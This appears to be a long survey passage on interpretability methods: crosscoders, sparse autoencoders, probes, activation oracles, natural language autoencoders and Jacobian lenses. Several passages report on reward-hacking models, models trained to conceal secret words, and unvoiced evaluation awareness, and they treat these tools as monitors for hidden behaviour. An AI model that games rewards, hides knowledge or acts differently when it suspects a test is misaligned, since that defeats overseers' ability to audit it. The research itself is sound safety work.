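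They also compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model alone. Between 23% (SigLIP) and 38% (ViT) of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ, so the missing matches may have nothing to do with joint training.

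In this design, the three models share a list but not the directions. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, shared the directions too. They used fixed random matrices to bring activations from the same three kinds of model to one width, then learned a shared dictionary and a private one for each model. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance and the full system 60%, compared with 71% for an ordinary SAE on a single model. Zhu and Luo compare their 54% with 20% for the universal SAE, but the universal SAE had the harder task of reconstructing one model's activations from another model's features, while their method reconstructs each model's activations from those same activations.

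Crosscoders can compare two models in the same way as they compare layers. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i^A$ in model A and $w_i^B$ in model B, the ratio

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert w_i^A\rVert}{\lVert w_i^A\rVert + \lVert w_i^B\rVert}$$

is near ½ for a shared feature and near 1 for one that only model A uses. The model with larger activations would otherwise dominate the loss, so *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first rescales each model's activations to a total variance of 1.

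In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken applied a crosscoder with 131,072 features to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model. Their crosscoder explained 82% of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder. One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening this feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen's answers about Tiananmen Square more truthful.

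Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates for further testing. They also caution that the other model may still represent the concept behind an exclusive feature, even though it has no linear counterpart to that feature. Because Llama and Qwen are both transformers, a difference like this one probably comes from their training rather than their design.

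Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared designs more directly by training a small mixture of experts and an ordinary ("dense") transformer on the same text. Each model had five layers and the same number of active parameters per token. Using a crosscoder on the third layer, they found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 used only by the dense model and 910 used only by the mixture of experts. They infer that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features.

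These counts depend heavily on how the crosscoder was built. In the first version, many features labelled as shared had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. Separately trained models have no common axes, so even an identical concept should have unrelated directions in the two. Chaudhari and colleagues, however, took this mismatch as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated sharing. They then forced a set of shared features to use the same direction in both models, although nothing in the models' training would have produced that agreement.

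### How far to trust the features

A second training run can produce a substantially different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random seed changes, although frequent and clearly interpretable ones tend to recur. Young found that fewer than 1% of individual features recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the number of features of each broad type was stable. The correlation of 0.81 in Wang and colleagues' test looks better partly because the test compares when features fire, not their exact directions, and lets several features share one match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

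Instability does less damage to claims about a feature that reappears across runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken found their Communist Party feature in all five runs, across three seeds and three sizes of the reserved set. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four runs.

Features can also divide up concepts misleadingly. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the activation for the token "short" is $a + b$, where $a$ is a unit vector for "starts with S" and $b$ is a perpendicular unit vector for the token itself. Two separate features reconstruct this with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature along $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, with strength $\sqrt2$, reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". A researcher who used that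 feature to detect words starting with S would miss some. Researchers can look for such gaps by training a probe for the same property and finding inputs where the probe is active but the feature isn't.

Feature splitting happens as dictionaries grow. Splitting is an improvement if one feature for "bank" becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks, but not if it becomes several that detect the word in slightly different contexts. We therefore can't infer how many concepts the model has from the number of features in a dictionary.

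A more fundamental objection is that features can look interpretable even when the network has learned nothing. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained transformers. The structure in these features comes from the text. Different tokens enter a random network as different vectors and mostly remain distinguishable, so an SAE can still find a feature for an opening bracket.

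The usual reply is that trained networks also have more abstract features, which a random network should lack. That may well be true, but then an interpretability score alone can't show what training added. The same concern applies to the Mamba comparison, whose best matches were mostly single-token features. Repeating that comparison on untrained copies of both models would show how much of the agreement comes from training.

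### Replacing the model's own computation

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still fail to capture what the network computes. The error weights every direction equally, but later layers may depend on a small component that the SAE left out. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction with the same number of active features doesn't reliably improve results on practical tasks.

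A stricter test is to run the network with the dictionary in place of the original parts. With a CLT, every MLP's output is replaced by the CLT's prediction, while the attention layers are kept. Barez and colleagues describe such a replacement for an 18-layer transformer. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

For a single prompt, researchers can build a replacement model that matches the original exactly. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, then add back whatever the CLT missed at each layer. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the CLT found the right features. The resulting model is nearly linear, which lets researchers trace how one feature contributes to another. Lindsey and colleagues used this approach to find the steps from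 Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the attention patterns are fixed, however, the analysis can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

CLTs are also expensive. For a model with $L$ layers of width $d$ and a dictionary $e$ times as wide, a CLT needs an encoder at each layer and a decoder for every pair of a layer and itself or a later one, for a total of

$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

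parameters. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and $e = 32$, that is about 300 billion, many times the size of the model it explains. A crosscoder for the same 32 layers would need 34 billion, because its size grows in proportion to depth, and an SAE for one layer about 1 billion.

Barez and colleagues report that training a CLT for Gemma-2-9B takes about 3,844 hours on one H100 GPU, or two and a half days on 64 of them. They assume the GPUs run at 50% efficiency, so the figure is probably an estimate rather than a record of an actual run. Thasarathan and colleagues trained their shared dictionary for three vision models in about three days on a single GPU, but it covered only the final layer of each model.

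## Training a probe or a language model to read activations

After an SAE finds features, researchers still have to interpret them. A researcher who starts with a question, such as whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, can instead train a second model to answer it from the activations. The second model can be a linear probe with a few thousand weights or a language model that answers in sentences. In both cases, a correct answer may come from the activations or from what the second model learned in its own training, and much of the research on these methods is about distinguishing the two.

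### Linear probes and their controls

Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested layers for syntactic categories, semantic roles and even sentence length. The linear probe that Alain and Bengio described in 2017 extends the yes-or-no probe from the spider example to any number of classes:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

where softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio trained a separate probe on each layer of several image classifiers and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.

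A linear probe can do little computation of its own, but it can still memorise its training labels. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, it can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 inputs, even a random one. Testing on new inputs reveals this, unless the same words appear in both the training and the test set.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks to measure that kind of memorisation. They gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, so "spider" might always be class 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

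Suppose a probe for parts of speech scores 95%, and the same kind of probe scores 90% on random labels. Its selectivity is only 5 points. The probe could have learned that "spider" is a noun in the same way that it learned that "spider" is class 3, so the 95% is weak evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. The layer may still have contributed more than 5 points, because the control measures how much the probe can memorise, which may be more than it memorised for parts of speech. A simpler probe that scored 93% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels would be less accurate but would give much stronger evidence.

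Comparing probes by accuracy and by selectivity can lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech in the language model ELMo were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second.

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring description length, which also reflects how much data the probe needs. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Sender and receiver then each train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

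With 1,000 inputs and two possible labels, encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives every remaining correct label a probability of 0.95, each takes 0.074 bits and the total is 167 bits. If a probe on another layer needed 800 examples to do equally well, the total would be 815 bits, even though both probes reach the same accuracy.

Usable information, from Xu and colleagues (2020), makes the choice of reader part of the definition. For an activation $T$, a property $Y$ and a class of readers $\mathcal V$,

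$$I_{\mathcal V}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid T), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f(Y \mid T)\bigr].$$

The second quantity is the average surprisal of $Y$, in bits, under the best reader in $\mathcal V$ given the activation. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same average for the best reader without the activation. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ minus the second quantity is ordinary mutual information.

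If activations are equally likely to be at each of the four corners $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and the property is whether the two coordinates have the same sign, the mutual information between the activations and the property is 1 bit. But the best linear probe gives both answers a probability of ½ at every corner, so the usable information for linear readers is zero. If the next layer stores the product of the two coordinates, a linear reader can get the full bit. Usable information can therefore increase with depth, whereas mutual information with the property cannot. This makes usable information a better description of what layers accomplish, but its value depends on the class of readers. The right class would be whatever the network's later layers can compute, which is usually unknown.

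### Erasing a property to find out whether the model uses it

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this with amnesic probing, which erases a property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change. They trained a linear probe, took its direction $w$, and removed that component from every activation:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w.$$

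They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. In BERT, how accurately a probe could predict a property did not reliably indicate how much erasing that property affected the model's word predictions.

If an intervention doesn't change the output, the model may still use the property. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear information intact. In the four-corner example, there is no linear direction to remove, but the next layer can compute the product. The information may also survive at other token positions, and later attention layers can retrieve it from there. The researcher may also have tested the wrong behaviour. For example, the "French" swap in Claude changed the language it named but not the language it wrote in.

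A change in the output is also ambiguous, because the erased directions may carry other information. A direction that separates singular from plural nouns might also help separate individuals from groups. Removing random directions is only a partial control for this, since a random direction usually carries less information than one chosen because it predicts something.

### Readers that answer in words

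Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and each probe predicts only one property from an activation. They could in principle use a language model to answer any question about an activation, if they can find a way to feed the activation into it.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses a language model to read activations, and needs no further training when the model reads its own. The researcher records an activation, then runs the model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", replacing the activation at a chosen token with the recorded one. The model's continuation is the answer. The lenses that turn an activation into scores for single words are special cases of Patchscopes.

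In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes on Llama-3.1-8B with six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency. Average accuracy was 38%, but the usual procedure inflates this figure. It tries every layer as the destination and counts a question as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer, which gives a 32-layer model 32 chances. With one source layer and one destination layer, accuracy was about 10%.

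LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model, the reader, to answer questions about a model's behaviour from its activations. The training data are conversations paired with questions and written answers. In each conversation, a system prompt (background instructions that come before the user's message) tells the model to adopt a persona or follow a rule. The reader receives one layer's activations for a stretch of the conversation, but not the text. It answered 64% of Li and colleagues' questions correctly.

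Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this design but trained on about a million examples of three kinds. To the LatentQA conversations they added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task that needs no labels, in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the second layer, each recorded activation $v_i$ is added to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

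$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ but discards its length, so that activations from any layer have a similar scale. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for one with 70 billion.

### Text inversion

LatentQA's 64% score is weak evidence about the model whose activations it read. An ordinary copy of Llama also scored 64% when Li and colleagues gave it the original text and no activations. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and an ordinary copy given only the reconstruction scored 64% too.

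A reader can therefore do well on these questions by text inversion, which means recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from it. Li and colleagues' results show that accuracy on these questions doesn't distinguish a reader that does this from one that doesn't, though they don't prove that LatentQA works this way. A reader that only recovers the prompt is of little use, because the researcher already has the prompt.

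A test can rule out text inversion only if the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, then gave it prompts containing only a person's name. The model that read Llama's activations had not been trained on the biographies. When the personal attributes were also invented, both Patchscopes and LatentQA scored zero on every question.

The reverse experiment used a reader trained on the biographies and a target model that wasn't. LatentQA answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers must have been correct guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but none of the knowledge can have come from the target model.

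Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on their own version of the biography test. Open-model oracles scored about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. Another test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Since the prompts contained neither the biographies nor the secret words, the oracles must have recovered information that was not in the text. The low scores on open models may be partly due to the target models, which answered open-ended questions about the people well but were close to chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions as yes-or-no.

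The same oracles did much worse when the surrounding text was less help. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning about both versions, so the tokens were identical even though the model had read different problems. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases and never correctly identified the missing information.

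They also asked the oracle why the model was about to backtrack in the middle of a calculation. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

Text inversion doesn't account for everything the oracle detects, though. When Qwen's activations were pushed slightly towards a "pirate" concept, the oracle detected the change before a language model could find any sign of it in Qwen's text.

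### Attempts to improve the readers

One response to text inversion is to train on questions that it can't answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They made three further changes:

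- The oracle received five neighbouring layers, at roughly 60 to 70% of the depth, instead of one.
- The text for the token-prediction task came from the model under study instead of from web pages.
- The injected activations were twice as strong.

On Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where zero is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers also became less vague, and the stronger injection raised the score on a test for invented details from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Further training on specific tasks never made the oracles better than simple linear probes.

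They recommend querying the oracle several times and keeping an answer only when most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring eight of ten answers to agree kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. This discards about 60% of the correct answers, which is a reasonable loss if false claims are harmful.

But agreement only helps when the errors vary. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, whatever the true answer.

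Poor results can also come from how researchers use an oracle. Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy on one sycophancy test was 50%, which is chance level. But the probability it gave to "Yes" was still a useful signal, because it was higher for a sycophantic example than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. Giving the oracle the last 50 activations instead of only the last one raised its average score for explaining changes of mind from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5.

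*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes text inversion explicit. Its reader is given no question and writes out its best reconstruction of the text, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the reconstruction already lacked the information. The paper compares this method with other readers, including the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses a small trained adapter to pass one model's activations to another. Each reader received a single activation from Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of a text of up to 64 tokens. The scores run from 0 to 1.

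| Reader | Main idea of the text | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| Reconstruction, first stage of training | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| Reconstruction, after four rounds of preference training | 0.593 | 0.624 |

Preference training rewards the better reconstructions among several attempts. The gain from this training is probably somewhat inflated, because the same language model provided the rewards and judged the final test. By the fourth round, 28% of the reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases. Every question is about the text, so even a perfect score would not show how the model interpreted it.

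### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

All the trained readers so far need examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer to a question like "what is the model thinking here?" Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using the activation itself as the check. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, trains two language models. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they minimise

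$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\bigr].$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through sampled words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

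The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparatory training, so the researchers first trained both models on short passages that Claude had written about what a language model might be attending to in each text. After this stage, the models typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80%.

To test whether a description was related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. This could simply mean that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely.

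Another experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not add the word "odd". The original behaviour was fragile, however, and did not recur on Anthropic's public interface.

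The most useful application may be detecting when a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any token's description mentioned an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion in its text. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and the rate on evaluations tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. These comparisons support using the rate as a relative measure, but they don't show how strongly the model suspects a test in any one case.

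Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims that Anthropic's reader for Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several tokens.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false passages for the first stage of training. The finished autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The share of the normal version's claims that were plausible also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

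Claude's false passages still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and that word may provide most of the information needed to rebuild the activation. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, explained 67% of the variance. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual training texts, so the exact figures may not carry over to Opus. But the objective has the same weakness there, because it rewards any description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, even a false one.

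Two methods of reading activations can also describe the same activation quite differently. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle's answers and an autoencoder's descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. Models asked to identify the true account of what the studied model was doing did somewhat better with the autoencoder's descriptions than with the oracle's answers.

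### Which models a reader can read

A linear probe needs only recorded activations and labels, so it works as easily on a recurrent network as on a transformer. Most language models trained to read activations start as copies of the model they read, so training them requires that model's weights. Training an autoencoder also takes far more compute than training an oracle. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

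Starting from a copy has another disadvantage when the model has hidden knowledge or behaviour, because the oracle may fail to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to give clues to a secret word, and then trained oracles on those models' activations. An oracle trained from the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained from a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained from a model with the same secret. A linear probe could still find the word inside these last oracles. They probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training example and never helped to answer the question. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* likewise found that an oracle trained from a model with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour. An auditor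 would therefore want a copy from before the behaviour appeared, which may not exist.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized Anthropic's autoencoder from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the known biases of the reward models used in training. That version had also been trained on text about an invented Oxford study of those biases. The autoencoder's verbalizer, which describes activations in words, mentioned the biases and sometimes named the study. But the verbalizer had inherited the same knowledge, so its descriptions don't prove that the activation contained it. This may not matter for an audit, since the knowledge came from the audited model either way, but it does matter when studying what a particular layer represents.

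A reader from a different model family would not inherit such knowledge, but it has to learn to read unfamiliar activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, average accuracy on their factual questions fell from 64% to about 8%. The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* does much better by first training an adapter to reconstruct text from the other model's activations. One small Qwen model could then read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. Its answers about Llama's activations were nearly as close in meaning to the reference answers as a Llama reader's were (similarity scores of 0.369 and 0.379). However, each new model or layer needs its own adapter, and the questions were again about the input text.

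All the models in that study were transformers, but the adapter doesn't require the model that supplies the activations to use attention. Its design comes from systems that connect an image network to a language model. In principle, an adapter could accept a Mamba model's residual stream, or its recurrent state if that were first flattened into a vector. An adapter trained only on the residual stream could miss information that the recurrent state holds for later tokens.

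## Translating intermediate layers into the model's own outputs

Most of the readers described so far need training, and their answers can come from that training instead of from the activation. A lens largely avoids this problem by decoding the activation with the model's own readout. The readout scores every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher gets a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position without choosing a concept beforehand or collecting labels. The three main lenses differ in what they do to the activation before it reaches the readout.

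### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does nothing to the activation at all:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the readout matrix, with one row per token. The result is what the model would predict if it skipped every layer after $\ell$. The lens works well when the later layers' additions to the residual stream don't change which tokens score highest, as is usual near the end of the network.

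Representational drift becomes a problem in earlier layers, because the logit lens decodes every concept using its final-layer direction, while earlier layers may represent the concept along a different one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the logit lens favoured some tokens over others, was unreliable in early layers, and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

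### The tuned lens

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues added a trained correction for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr).$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\Vert\, p_\ell)\bigr],$$

where $p_\ell$ is the lens's prediction, $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. The model supplies the targets, so nobody has to label anything.

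The tuned lens's training objective rewards using any information in the activation that helps predict the output, even information that has no effect on the output. Suppose a late attention layer copies the answer from an earlier token, and the activation at the current position correlates with that answer but plays no part in producing it. The tuned lens will learn to read the answer from the current activation, although changing that activation would not change the output.

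The tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer early. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58% of the depth, and showed "Mars" and "red" only in later layers.

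In the first third of the network, the tuned lens hardly used the activation. Its matrix was close to the identity, and it outperformed the logit lens because of the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

The correction makes little difference for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open model can stand in for a closed one, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses instead of the logit lens. The change had no apparent effect on the results for 100 prompts, though the check used a single random seed.

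### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It needs no trained correction, because it measures how the later layers respond to small changes. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts, over positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

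Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the copied-answer example, the derivative is zero, so the Jacobian lens would not pick up the correlation.

Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in one sentence. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, strengthening the "spider" component raises the score for 8. In most other texts, it should raise the scores for "spider" and related words, either immediately or a few tokens later. The average keeps this tendency and mostly removes the link to 8.

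The standard version uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For one sequence, a backward pass from a single coordinate of the final activation gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once. A model of width 4,096 therefore needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, or about 4 million for all 1,000 sequences. But in Anthropic's tests, ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses, and using 1,000 improved results only modestly. Once the matrices are computed, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. The method needs only gradients and a readout, and researchers have also fitted such lenses to Mamba and looped models.

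The lens also gives each token $w$ a direction at layer $\ell$,

$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row in $W_U$. On average, and for small changes, this is the direction that raises the token's score fastest. The spider-to-ant swap used two of these vectors.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two words, "spider" with the readout direction $(1, 0)$ and "ant" with $(0, 1)$. An early layer represents a spider as $h = (0, 1)$, and the later layers rotate every activation clockwise by 90°:

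$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model's output is "spider". The logit lens applies the readout to $h$ itself, which gives 0 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", so it ranks the wrong word first. The Jacobian lens multiplies by $J$ first and ranks "spider" first. (A tuned lens with enough varied training data would learn the same rotation.)

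Now suppose that in half of all contexts the later layers rotate the activation counterclockwise instead. The Jacobian in those contexts is $-J$, and the average is

$$\tfrac12 J + \tfrac12(-J) = 0.$$

Every activation now gives both words the same score, so the readout no longer shows the content. Yet the content has a strong effect in every context, raising the score for "spider" in half of them and lowering it in the others.

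If the clockwise contexts make up three quarters of the total, the average is $\tfrac12 J$. The normalisation step restores the length, so "spider" still ranks first here. But a real activation mixes many concepts, and a concept whose effects partly cancel would rank below others whose effects always agree.

### Recovering steps that the model does not write down

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, which covered two-step facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens scored 1 if, for every prompt, it ranked that concept first at some layer, and less if it ranked the concept lower.

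The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step facts and associations, and by a substantial one on the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

Taking the best rank over all layers is lenient because each layer gives a lens another chance, but the same rule applied to all three lenses. Interventions are a stricter test. On the two-step tasks, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting either other lens's direction. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often in all three Claude models tested.

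The order in which concepts appear can also be informative. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer rose in the rankings together at first. Then 21 reached first place at around 71% of the depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another run, showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

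### The workspace experiments

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results through global workspace theory. This neuroscience theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They look only for similar functions in language models and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

There are more lens directions than coordinates, so some combination of them can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to sums of a few lens directions (usually at most 25) with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

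This small part largely determined what the model reported. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers averaged activations to build a vector for each item, without using the lens, and split it into its J-space part, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped at the same strength. The J-space part was likely to have some advantage, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words.

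Effects on reasoning follow less directly from how the method is built. Besides the two-step swaps, the team tested whether the same swap works across many questions. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and did the same for months, animals and number words. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the single-token ones.

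The team also deleted the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

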